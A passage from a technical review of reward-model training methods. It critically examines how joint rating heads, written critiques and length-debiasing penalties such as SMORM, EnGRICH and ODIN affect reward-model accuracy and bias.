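| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with plain loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |

The best rating model and the best comparison model performed about equally well, and training on one kind of label and then the other did slightly better than either. The two kinds of label overlap heavily, since the gap in helpfulness ratings correlates with the preference at 0.90. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons add information.

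The five-attribute model scored 0.6 points lower on RewardBench than the helpfulness-only model, even though Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tuned the weights of its five ratings on that benchmark. They also used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of each model, so differences of half a point are weak evidence in either direction.

### One backbone and two heads

Zhang and colleagues train on both kinds of label at once. They call their method SMORM, for "joint single and multi-objective reward model". If $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of a response's ratings and $W$ is the rating head, with one column per attribute, the loss is

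$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|W^\top\phi_\theta(x,y) - \mathbf{a}\big\|^2$$

The default λ is 1. The rated responses need not be the compared ones. One pass through the backbone gives three possible scores:

- SMORM-F uses the comparison head, $w^\top\phi_\theta(x,y)$.
- SMORM-L uses the plain average of the predicted ratings.
- SMORM-M averages the scores from both heads.

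In SMORM-F, the ratings can affect the score only by changing the backbone, as with GRM's text loss. In SMORM-L, they train the score directly.

SMORM-M combines ratings, which run from 0 to 4, with comparison scores, which have no fixed range and often differ by several points. If the comparison head puts two responses 5 points apart and their average ratings differ by 0.5, the ratings contribute a tenth as much to the combined gap as the comparison head does. With gaps like these, SMORM-M would rank responses almost exactly as SMORM-F does.

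### What improved and what got worse

Zhang and colleagues combined 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback with HelpSteer2's human ratings. In a larger setting, they combined 400,000 comparisons with UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated about 240,000 responses.

| RewardBench average (%) | Comparison head, alone | Comparison head, joint | Rating head, alone | Rating head, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
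| Gemma 2B, 40,000 comparisons | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 comparisons | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 comparisons | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 comparisons | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

Both heads improved in every setting. The advantage over GRM is less certain. With Mistral and 40,000 comparisons, SMORM-F scores 77.8%, which is 1.4 points above the best of the four GRM scores that Zhang and colleagues list. But Yang and colleagues' own paper reports higher GRM scores, from 77.8% to 78.6%.

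The comparison head also improved most on data unlike its training data. With Gemma trained on 400,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2's ratings, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 76.0% on held-out Unified-Feedback comparisons and from 73.4% to 83.2% on HHH-Alignment.

However, the joint model had more data than the comparison-only baseline, including about 20,000 carefully rated responses. A fairer baseline would convert those ratings into extra comparisons. The closest test of this used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and comparisons derived from UltraFeedback's ratings. Average accuracy rose from 52.9% to 56.4%, but this is weak evidence because almost all of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 36.7% to 49.6%, which is no better than guessing.

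The Mistral rating head's 13.9-point gain with 40,000 comparisons came mostly from ordinary chat, which rose from 71.8% to 94.4%, and safety, which rose from 54.3% to 83.6%. HelpSteer2 excludes unsafe content, so the model probably learned something about safety from the comparisons that it could not learn from the ratings.

The same head's accuracy on Chat-Hard, RewardBench's difficult chat category, fell from 65.1% to 61.0% when it was trained alongside 400,000 comparisons. A model trained on those comparisons alone scored 52.4%, so they may have shifted the shared features toward preferences that are less accurate in this category.

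The drop might not mean worse agreement with people, though. GPT-4 supplied both the UltraFeedback ratings and some of Chat-Hard's answer labels. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared their best model with a competitor whose training data included GPT-4 judgments. The competitor led by 11 to 19 points on the parts of Chat-Hard with GPT-4's labels, but by at most about 2 points on the parts with human labels. Joint training may have reduced the rating head's agreement with GPT-4 specifically. Separate scores for the GPT-4-labeled and human-labeled parts would settle this.

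Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight of the rating loss from 0.01 to 10. The comparison head beat its baseline at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 but fell slightly below it at 10. The rating head fell slightly below its own baseline at 0.01. Each head thus did worst against its baseline when the other head's loss had the most relative weight. The useful range was still wide, at least by the RewardBench average, which can hide drops in single categories.

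### How style ratings can override quality

Predicting verbosity separately from correctness does not help if the final score adds them back together. Consider a short correct answer and a longer one with a factual error:

| Rating | Short, correct | Long, with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 3 |
| Correctness | 4 | 3 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 1 | 2 |
| Verbosity | 1 | 3 |
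| Plain average | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| HelpSteer2's weighted score | 6.95 | 6.15 |

Every rating here is accurate, but the plain average ranks the wrong answer higher because it counts higher verbosity as better. A negative weight on verbosity would fix this pair but could rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for both errors. It includes each right and wrong answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In "easy" pairs the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in "hard" pairs the wrong answer does.

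Zhang and colleagues scored these pairs with a model trained only on HelpSteer2's ratings and with the joint model's rating head. The numbers below are the average rating of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. The last row is their sum, which approximates the effect of a plain average (Zhang and colleagues don't specify how they normalized the ratings).

| Right minus wrong | Ratings only, easy pairs | Ratings only, hard pairs | Joint, easy pairs | Joint, hard pairs |
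|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Coherence | 0.41 | −0.28 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Complexity | 0.90 | −0.56 | 0.26 | −0.30 |
| Verbosity | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.30 | 0.33 |
| Sum | 0.93 | −0.21 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

On hard pairs, the ratings-only model rated the right answers as more helpful and more correct, but its lower ratings for their complexity and coherence outweighed this. On easy pairs, it favored the right answers for a bad reason, because it rated them as more complex even though it also rated them as less correct. Zhang and colleagues blame both verbosity and complexity for such errors, but in these averages the verbosity rating barely differed between right and wrong answers, and most of the distortion came from complexity.

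Joint training fixed the totals, but the joint model unexpectedly gave the more elaborate answers lower verbosity ratings in both kinds of pairs. Either the normalization flipped the sign or the rating no longer measures verbosity. In the second case, the rating head would rank answers better partly because one of its ratings had become wrong.

Zhang and colleagues added a small network, trained on the comparisons, that chooses attribute weights for each input. It raised the Mistral rating head's Chat-Hard accuracy from 61.8% to 80.5% and its RewardBench average from 79.9% to 89.0%, just above the 88.8% of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 ratings alone. They didn't try the same network on a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on ratings, so it is unclear how much of the final score depends on joint training.

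Giving each quality its own rating doesn't reliably separate the qualities. Liu, Yao and colleagues examined Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a very large model trained on HelpSteer2. Its correctness ratings clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones only in the safety category, and the two groups overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. Its accuracy on hard pairs was 56.1%, compared with 46.6% for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that had the highest overall average. This is some evidence that ratings reduce the preference for style, but the difference in size could also explain the higher accuracy.

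### Optimization on shifted prompts

Zhang and colleagues also ran SMORM on the shifted-prompt test in which GRM had overoptimized. The training comparisons came from Skywork and the test prompts from Unified-Feedback. SMORM was also trained on HelpSteer2's ratings.

With Gemma, the gold scores for SMORM-F and SMORM-M kept rising under both PPO and best-of-n selection, and ended higher than those of every other method. Averaging two separately trained models, one for comparisons and one for ratings, worked well under PPO but did worse than an ordinary reward model under best-of-n, so the benefit seems to depend on sharing a backbone. A method with a separate head for length improved slightly under best-of-n but got worse under PPO.

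With Mistral, SMORM's lead was larger on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones. But the ordinary reward model showed no clear overoptimization on the unfamiliar prompts, so this lead is evidence that SMORM achieved better scores, not that it prevented overoptimization.

GPT-4o also compared policies on 500 prompts. In the setting with 40,000 comparisons, it preferred the SMORM-F policy to the ordinary reward model's policy 75.7% of the time and to GRM's 69.5% of the time.

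Both judges may themselves favor elaborate answers. Liu, Yao and colleagues report results for what appears to be the same gold reward model. It was 87.1% accurate on easy pairs but only 35.3% accurate on hard ones, where the wrong answer was more elaborate. GPT-4o's instructions included rating the "level of detail". A policy could therefore do well with both judges just by learning to write in more detail. The GRM experiments used the same gold model, so this weakness affects them too.

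Zhang and colleagues scored the policies' responses with SMORM's rating head. The policy trained against the ordinary reward model improved only in complexity and verbosity and declined in the other three attributes, while the SMORM-F policy improved in all five. This is encouraging but partly circular, because the rating head shares a backbone with the reward used to train the SMORM-F policy. That policy also became more verbose by SMORM's own measure. Human judgments of responses matched for length would be much better evidence.

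### The first theorem and its correlation assumption

Zhang and colleagues offer two theorems to explain their results. Let $r_s$ be the comparison score and $r_m$ the average predicted rating. The first theorem states that for every response

$$r_m(x,y) \ \ge\ c\,r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* concludes that a policy with a high comparison score must also have decent ratings, and that this is why SMORM-F performed about as well as SMORM-M. A simpler explanation may be that the two heads score on different scales.

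The proof holds the features fixed and replaces the preference loss with a squared loss, so that both heads have exact solutions. It then splits the rating head into a part in the same direction as the comparison head and a remainder. The first part contributes $c\,r_s$ to the rating. Because the features are bounded, the remainder can lower the rating by at most $\varepsilon$.

Substituting the exact solutions into the definition of $c$ shows what it measures:

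$$c = \frac{\text{average gap in } r_m \text{ between chosen and rejected responses}}{\text{average gap in } r_s \text{ between chosen and rejected responses}}$$

The theorem's assumption that ratings and preferences correlate positively therefore requires the rating head to score chosen responses at least as high as rejected ones, averaged over the comparisons. Running a rating model on the comparison data would test this.

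The assumption is plausible for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where the correlation was 0.90. But the same annotators supplied both kinds of label in that dataset, and they were instructed to penalize unnecessary verbosity and to choose the shorter answer in a tie. Other people, with other habits, made the comparisons in SMORM's training data. A positive average can also hide a systematic disagreement. The ratings-only model had a total of 0.93 on RM-Bench's easy pairs and −0.21 on the hard ones. An equal mix of the two would average above zero and satisfy the assumption, even though the model favors the wrong answer on average in the hard half.

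Even where the assumption holds, the theorem proves little. Any linear score on bounded features already has a lower bound, so the inequality is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small, and Zhang and colleagues don't estimate $\varepsilon$. The response with the higher comparison score can also have the lower average rating. With $c=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=1$, comparison scores of 4 and 2 guarantee average ratings of at least 1 and 0, but the actual averages could be 1.2 and 3. Finally, the proof holds the features fixed, so it applies equally to two heads trained separately on a frozen backbone and can't explain why joint training helps.

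### The second theorem and the missing bias

The second theorem states that joint training lowers the mean squared error of both heads. A preliminary lemma connects this error to preferences: the slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, so small errors in the scores mean small errors in the predicted preference probabilities. The main argument then divides the error into three parts:

$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise in the labels}$$

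Ratings add to the *Fisher information*, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters, and so lower the variance. Joint training doesn't change the noise, and Zhang and colleagues assume the bias is about zero, given enough model capacity and training.

That last step does not account for the distortion. If the ratings reflect a different standard from the comparisons, training may fit the shared parameters to a compromise between the two, and more data of the same kind will not remove the resulting bias.

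The coefficient on detail from the earlier example shows how much this can matter. Suppose people's true coefficient is 0.5. The comparisons alone estimate it without bias and with variance $V_c$. The ratings alone estimate it with variance $V_r$, but their estimates center on a value that is off by $\delta$. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives

$$\text{bias} = \delta\,\frac{V_c}{V_c+V_r}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{V_c V_r}{V_c+V_r}$$

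A little algebra shows that the combined estimate has a lower squared error than the comparisons alone exactly when

$$\delta^2 < V_c + V_r$$

With $V_c = 0.04$ and $V_r = 0.01$, the comparisons alone have an error of 0.04. Adding the ratings has these effects:

| Ratings center on | Joint estimate centers on | Variance | Squared bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.008 |
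| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.102 | 0.110 |

The theorem covers only the reduction in variance, which is the same in every row. In the last row, the joint estimate is more precise but much less accurate.

The ratings help here as long as they are off by less than 0.22. Ten times as many comparisons would lower $V_c$ to 0.004 and this limit to 0.12, so ratings that help with a small comparison dataset can hurt with a large one. SMORM's gains for the comparison head shrank from 6.8 to 4.6 points with Gemma and from 9.3 to 3.5 with Mistral when the number of comparisons grew tenfold. The rating dataset also changed, so this is only suggestive.

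The proof also uses the positive correlation between ratings and preferences, but the sign of that correlation doesn't affect the result. In the proof, correlated labels make the two heads' gradients point in similar directions, which adds information about the comparison score. The formula squares the inner product of the gradients, however, so an inner product of −1 adds as much information as +1. The theorem would therefore give the same improvement for ratings that are negatively correlated with the comparisons.

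### A check on robot rewards

In a similar robotics experiment, comparisons are the auxiliary task instead. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on videos of robots to predict how much of the task is complete at each frame, whether the robot has succeeded, and which of two videos shows the better attempt. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the three losses.

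The comparisons need no new human labels. Some pair an expert's attempt with a failed one, some pair videos of different tasks, and some pair a video with a partly rewound copy.

In one experiment, Liang and colleagues trained on 1,709 successful simulated attempts and tested on unseen tasks. Adding the preference loss raised the score for ranking successful and failed attempts from 0.63 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect. It also lowered the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in successful videos from 0.96 to 0.90. When they added 1,929 failed attempts to the training data, the ranking score rose to 0.92 and the correlation to 0.98.

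The preference loss thus hurt performance on the main task when the model was trained only on successes, but not when the data was more varied. In a larger test on videos from new scenes, it raised the ranking score from 0.31 to 0.54 without lowering the progress correlation. The progress labels are crude, since they assume that a successful robot advances at a constant rate. A model that correctly recognized a pause would score lower against these labels, so the drop from 0.96 to 0.90 may not mean that the model got worse at judging progress.

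## Written critiques trained alongside the score

A written critique can give more information than a rating because it can name the flaw that decided a comparison. Human critiques are expensive, so most reward models that learn from critiques use ones written by another language model. In image editing, such critiques made a reward model clearly more accurate, though text that only described the images produced about half of the gain. Model-written critiques also reflect the critic's standards, which may differ from those of the people who made the comparisons.

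### How Joint Reward Modeling works

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model to judge edited images. Its input is the original image, the edited image and the instruction, such as a request to replace apples with oranges. The backbone is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model. The reward head uses the features from a special token at the end of the input to give one score for following the instruction and another for visual quality. A language head on the same backbone learns to write a critique. Developers switch off the language head after training, so scoring an image takes no more computation than with an ordinary reward model.

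The preference loss differs slightly from the usual one because it treats each score as uncertain. If edit $i$ has a score with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, then

$$P(i \succ j) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(r_i - r_j)\big], \qquad r_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, s_i^2),\quad r_j \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_j, s_j^2)$$

and the ranking loss is $L_{\text{rank}} = -\,\mathbb{E}[\log P]$. A gap of 2 between the means predicts an 88% preference if both scores are certain, but only about 73% if each has a standard deviation of 2. The model can therefore be less confident about pairs that annotators judge inconsistently.

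The language loss is the ordinary next-token loss on the critique. As with GRM's text-generation loss, it has weight α and the ranking loss has weight $1-\alpha$. The default α of 0.7 makes the auxiliary weight λ about 2.3, more than 200 times GRM's usual weight. The two weights aren't directly comparable, because GRM sums its loss over tokens and the critique loss is probably averaged, although Yang, Long and colleagues write it as a sum.

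GPT-5 wrote critiques for 200,000 samples from an existing preference dataset. It received the images, the instruction and the dataset's 1-to-4 score for the edit, and had to justify that score. It also had to mark each edited region with a box and refer to the boxes in its reasoning.

### Reasons, descriptions and shuffled text

A gain from this training could come from the reasons in the critiques or just from practice at writing about images. To test this, Yang, Long and colleagues changed the text but kept the images, preference labels and architecture the same, then measured accuracy on the benchmarks EditReward-Bench and MMRB2.

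| Text for the language head | EditReward-Bench (%) | MMRB2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ranking loss only) | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| Critiques shuffled between samples | 68.3 | 59.2 |
| Neutral captions | 82.3 | 67.1 |
| Critiques written without seeing the score | 84.0 | 68.2 |
| Critiques written to justify the score | 85.1 | 69.3 |

Captions alone gave 3.1 of the 5.9 points gained on EditReward-Bench and 1.9 of the 4.1 points gained on MMRB2, so about half of the gain did not require any explicit judgment. Yang, Long and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from evaluative text that matches the sample, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Some of the gain from captions may still come from information about quality, because the captions described the main visible change. For example, a caption that mentions a cat when the instruction asked for a dog shows that the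 edit failed.

Whether the critique writer saw the score mattered less. Critiques written without it kept 4.8 of the 5.9 points on one benchmark and 3.0 of the 4.1 on the other. The remaining 1.1 points on each could come from the score, since it puts edits on a common scale, as the ratings in HelpSteer2 do. Training a head to predict the score without any text would have tested this.

Training on shuffled critiques lowered the EditReward-Bench score by 10.9 points, one of the clearest cases of negative transfer in a reward model. The drop shows that the match between critique and sample matters, but shuffling is not a neutral control because each shuffled critique describes a different edit. The language head therefore does best by writing a typical critique that ignores the images, which probably trains the backbone to ignore them too. Unrelated books and web pages helped GRM, but that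 text didn't train the model to misdescribe its input, and its loss had a far smaller weight.

With matching critiques, the weight could vary widely without doing harm:

| α | λ | EditReward-Bench (%) | MMRB2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 83.2 | 68.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 84.3 | 68.9 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 85.1 | 69.3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 84.7 | 70.9 |

The default weight of 0.7 gives the best score on EditReward-Bench, so if that benchmark guided the choice, the reported gain on it is slightly too high. Scores on MMRB2 were still improving at 0.9. A text loss can evidently have most of the weight when its text is about what the model has to judge.

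Yang, Long and colleagues suggest that critiques work by making the features richer. They measured *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions over which the features spread, and found 46.9 with the ranking loss alone, 78.7 with captions and 91.8 with critiques. The caption figure is doubtful because the other two equal the exponential of the reported spectral entropy, but the same calculation for captions gives 60.5. They don't report the effective rank with shuffled critiques. If it rose there too, while accuracy fell, richer features would be a poor explanation.

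The critiques also improved the policy trained against the reward model. An image-editing model trained against the ranking-only reward model gained 0.82 points on GEdit-Bench and 0.23 on ImageEdit-Bench. With the joint reward model, it gained 1.00 and 0.50, and three repeated runs averaged 0.95 and 0.48.

### Writing the critique before scoring

In *Joint Reward Modeling*, the critique can change the score only through the shared backbone. The earlier *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) had the reward model write a critique of each response and then score the prompt, response and critique together. This takes longer, but the model can work through a problem in writing before scoring the response. A mistake in the critique can also directly change the score.

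They trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in three steps:

1. The backbone and language head learn to imitate critiques by a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B.
2. The trained model writes its own critiques of all the training responses, and these replace the larger model's critiques.
3. A new reward head trains on the preference loss, using the model's own critiques as input. The critique loss continues with weight λ so that the model doesn't forget how to write critiques.

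RewardBench accuracy rose by 4.65 points for the smaller model and 5.84 for the larger one, compared with ordinary reward models on the same backbones. In best-of-16 selection, the win rate rose by 1.84 and 0.89 points.

When Ankner and colleagues skipped the second step and kept the 405B model's critiques, RewardBench accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the smaller model and 3.03 for the larger one. The smaller model then scored about a point below an ordinary reward model that used no critiques. In best-of-16 selection, both sizes did worse than their ordinary counterparts. Performance fell because the reward head had learned to rely on better critiques than it would receive in use. This problem can't arise in *Joint Reward Modeling*, whose reward head never takes a critique as input.

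Averaging scores over up to 16 critiques of the same response helped only on reasoning, by at most 0.70 points. The benefit was consistent only for solutions with one or two steps. For longer solutions, accuracy declined beyond eight critiques.

These results don't show whether it is better to write a critique before scoring or to use critiques only in training, because the two papers study different tasks and neither trains both designs on the same data. A critique written before scoring may help explain the score, although the score may not depend on it. The language head in *Joint Reward Modeling* can still write a critique on request, but the model computes the score without it, so the critique may not reflect what determined the score.

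### Inheriting the critic's standards

A model that learns to predict critiques has to represent the critic's judgments about what matters. If the critic emphasizes detail more than people do, for example, the critique loss may make detail more prominent in the shared features, and the reward head may then give it more weight. As with biased ratings, more critiques from the same critic would reinforce the bias.

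The critic's instructions also shape these standards. GPT-5's instructions defined a perfect edit as one that leaves the background perfectly preserved. If an annotator gave an edit the top score because it also improved the lighting of the whole scene, GPT-5 would have to justify that score with some other reason, possibly an invented one. Showing the critic the assigned score keeps its verdicts in line with the dataset, but doesn't ensure that its reasons match the annotator's.

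GPT-5's own verdicts were a poor guide to the human labels. Its accuracy on EditReward-Bench was 75.5%, below the ranking-only model's 79.2%, so the joint model can't have reached 85.1% just by copying GPT-5. It could still have moved toward GPT-5 on the pairs where GPT-5 disagrees with people. Imagine 1,000 simple pairs, of which GPT-5 gets 755 right:

| Hypothetical model | Right where GPT-5 is right (of 755) | Right where GPT-5 is wrong (of 245) | Overall accuracy (%) |
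|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking loss only | 645 | 147 | 79.2 |
| With critiques | 741 | 110 | 85.1 |

Overall accuracy rises by 5.9 points, as it did in the experiment, while accuracy on the disputed pairs falls from 60% to 45%. Yang, Long and colleagues don't report results for these pairs separately. Separate results, or new human labels for the pairs, would show whether the critiques caused a distortion.

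Such a distortion would be even harder to see in the experiments of Ankner and colleagues, because Llama 3.1 405B chose the preferred response in every training pair, wrote the original critiques and judged the best-of-16 results. If it overvalued some quality, the labels, critiques and judgments would all share the error. RewardBench is a more independent test, and the gains there suggest that the critiques taught the reward model something more general than Llama's preferences.

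The critic's ability matters as well as its preferences. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) compared several critics on the same backbones. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA backbone, critiques by a small Llama 2 chat model lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 43.1% on reasoning and from 60.0% to 38.8% on safety, while critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised it to 75.0% and 62.7%. The weak critiques did raise accuracy on ordinary chat from 20.1% to 56.7%, but the baseline there was far below chance, which suggests some other fault. On a 35-billion-parameter backbone, the same weak critiques changed reasoning and safety accuracy by about 2 points or less.

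One way to avoid a stronger critic's standards is to train the reward model on its own critiques. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had the model's backbone write several critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. They kept a pair of responses only if the chosen one had the higher average score, then had the model summarize or rank its critiques to improve them. Training began on the critique loss alone and shifted toward the preference loss in the last epoch, because reward models tend to overfit when trained repeatedly on the same comparisons. Accuracy was 3.7% to 7.3% higher than with standard reward models and language-model judges.

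The filter makes the critiques agree with human labels partly by discarding the labels that the model disagrees with. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of concise and detailed answers and choose the concise one 60 times. A model that favors detail might agree with 20 of those 60 choices and 36 of the other 40. The filter keeps only these 56 pairs, which raises the detailed answer's share of wins from 40% to 64%. The discarded pairs could have corrected the model's bias toward detail. Filtering only the critiques, while keeping every pair for the preference loss, would avoid this.

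### Human critiques in EnGRICH

The other remedy is to get critiques from people. Much of the recent work on this concerns generative reward models that write a critique before naming the better response. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for naming the response people preferred. Since there are only two possible answers, a model can earn this reward even when its critique is bad. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique failed to match the human one in 26% of the cases where its verdict was correct. The figure for a 7-billion-parameter reward model was 44%.

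The same paper provides some evidence that a model's standards for critiques differ from people's. On 49 hand-labeled examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was sound 73% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 92% when it instead measured how closely the critique's main points matched those of a human critique. The cheaper GPT-5 mini went from 49% to 86%.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained generative reward models on 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with human critiques. They used these critiques to supervise the other 48,000 comparisons as well:

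1. Qwen3.7-Max turns each human critique into a *rubric*, a short list of points that a good critique should make.
2. A rubric generator learns to write such rubrics from the prompt and the two responses alone.
3. A verifier learns to label each point as matched, missing or incorrect in a given critique.
4. During reinforcement learning, the reward model earns nothing for a wrong verdict. For a correct one, it earns 1 plus half the critique's score.
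5. The rubric generator keeps training too. Its rubrics should rank critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones and, where human critiques exist, agree with the human-derived rubric's ranking.

With $m$ points matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect, the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique that matches two points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 0.57 and earns a total reward of 1.29. The critique score is an extra reward, but it serves the same purpose in training as an auxiliary loss. If all eight attempts at a comparison reach the wrong verdict, the reward model revises one of them using the rubric and the verifier's labels, without seeing the right answer. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original attempt.

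The table gives average scores over seven reward-model benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on preference labels only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Adding a reward for similarity to human critiques | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| EnGRICH, critique supervision on the 12,000 pairs only | 67.2 | 67.4 |
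| EnGRICH, rubric generator frozen after learning from human critiques | 66.2 | 66.7 |

EnGRICH beat training on preference labels alone by about 3 points on both backbones. The Qwen model gained 1.9 points on held-out comparisons from HelpSteer3, the dataset that contains the critiques. It gained more on HREF (6.4 points) and a writing benchmark (5.1 points), which test agreement with the preferences of people who did not write the critiques.

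Human critiques alone were not enough, though. Imitating them made the Qwen model worse, and rewarding similarity to them barely changed either average. With the rubric generator frozen, the Gemma model did slightly worse than with preference labels alone. Continuing to train the rubric generator was therefore crucial, and for 48,000 of the 60,000 comparisons, that training used only preference labels. Some of EnGRICH's gain probably comes from using those labels a second time.

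Li and colleagues also varied the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 preference labels. Benchmark results and critique quality improved as the number grew. This is good evidence that the human critiques helped, but it doesn't show that humans have to write them, because the pairs without human critiques had no model-written ones in their place. A direct test would have a model critique the same 12,000 pairs and leave everything else unchanged.

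Models also process the human critiques at several stages. Qwen3.7-Max selects the points for a rubric, and GPT-5.5 scores how well the final critiques match the human ones. The match is still poor by this measure, with EnGRICH's critiques scoring only about 18 to 19 out of 100 on comparisons that all the tested models got right. The critique reward did, however, reduce the share of correct verdicts with poorly matching critiques from 25.8% to 17.1% on Gemma and from 34.2% to 28.1% on Qwen.

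Policies trained against the Gemma reward models showed a similar advantage. On IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether responses follow explicit instructions, the starting policy scored 84.8%. Training against the reward model trained on preference labels alone lowered this to 83.7%, while training against EnGRICH raised it to 87.1%. Because IFEval's rules are fixed, a preference that the reward model had picked up from another language model could not have inflated this result.

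## Penalties that remove length, style and other information

Unlike critiques and ratings, which add information to a reward model's features, some auxiliary losses remove information that developers suspect the model relies on but should ignore. Some target a named attribute, such as length, while others compress all the features and let training determine what to keep. Both kinds have made reward models less dependent on style, but a penalty on length also removes any part of quality that correlates with length, and compression can keep a bias that predicts the labels well.

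### ODIN's two heads

An early method for length bias came from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*. They put two heads on one backbone, a quality head with score $r_Q$ and a length head with score $r_L$. The preference loss applies to the sum of the two scores, so together the heads have to explain the annotators' choices. An auxiliary loss then pushes the part related to length into the length head:

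$$L_{\text{len}} = \big|\rho(r_Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r_L, \ell)$$

$\ell$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation within a training batch, which measures linear association on a scale from −1 to 1. A further penalty, $|w_Q \cdot w_L|$, pushes the two heads' weight vectors toward a right angle. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses $r_Q$ alone as the reward.

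Orthogonal weight vectors don't ensure that the two heads' scores are uncorrelated. If each head reads a different feature and those features correlate at 0.8, so do the scores. Decorrelating the scores therefore depends mostly on the correlation penalty.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model on 22,065 comparisons, with both auxiliary weights at 1.

| Reward model | Rank correlation of score with length | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy, chosen response longer (%) | Accuracy, chosen response shorter (%) |
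|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.42 | 70.1 | 86.8 | 39.3 |
| Length loss only | −0.04 | 70.1 | 83.3 | 44.8 |
| Length loss and right-angle penalty | 0.01 | 69.2 | 82.4 | 45.4 |

Overall accuracy barely moved because the gains on one kind of pair offset the losses on the other. More surprisingly, much of the preference for length remained, even though the full ODIN model's scores had almost no correlation with length. People chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. The accuracies in the table imply that the plain model chose it in about 78% and the full ODIN model in about 73%.

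One likely reason is that the penalty measures correlation across a batch, which mixes responses to different prompts. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 tokens with scores of 1 and 2, and another has responses of 300 and 400 tokens with scores of 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between score and length over all four responses is zero, yet the longer response wins both comparisons. The preference loss doesn't constrain the average score for each prompt, so a model can satisfy the penalty by lowering all the scores for prompts that get long answers. Penalizing the correlation between differences in score and differences in length within each pair would prevent this.

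The policies trained with ODIN did improve, and Chen and colleagues took unusual care to control for length in the evaluation. They compared these policies with ones trained on a plain reward model with a length penalty during reinforcement learning, matching average response lengths at roughly 220, 238 and 265 tokens. Eight college students rated the responses and preferred ODIN's at all three lengths. The study was small, with 60 prompts in each comparison, but most work on reward models lacks this kind of evidence.

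### How DIR trains an estimator to fail

A correlation can miss a dependence on length that isn't a straight line. Imagine that responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens are equally common and score 0, 1 and 0. The correlation is zero, although length completely determines the score. *Mutual information* detects such a dependence:

$$I(U;V) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}\right]$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only if the two are independent. For the three lengths it is 0.64, using natural logarithms.

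Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, built a penalty on this measure. Their method, DIR, trains two networks against each other:

1. For every training pair, the developer records an attribute $b$, such as whether the chosen response is the longer one.
2. The backbone produces features for both responses, and the method takes their difference, $\Delta\phi = \phi_\theta(x,y^+) - \phi_\theta(x,y^-)$.
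3. A small estimator network $q$ learns to predict $b$ from $\Delta\phi$.
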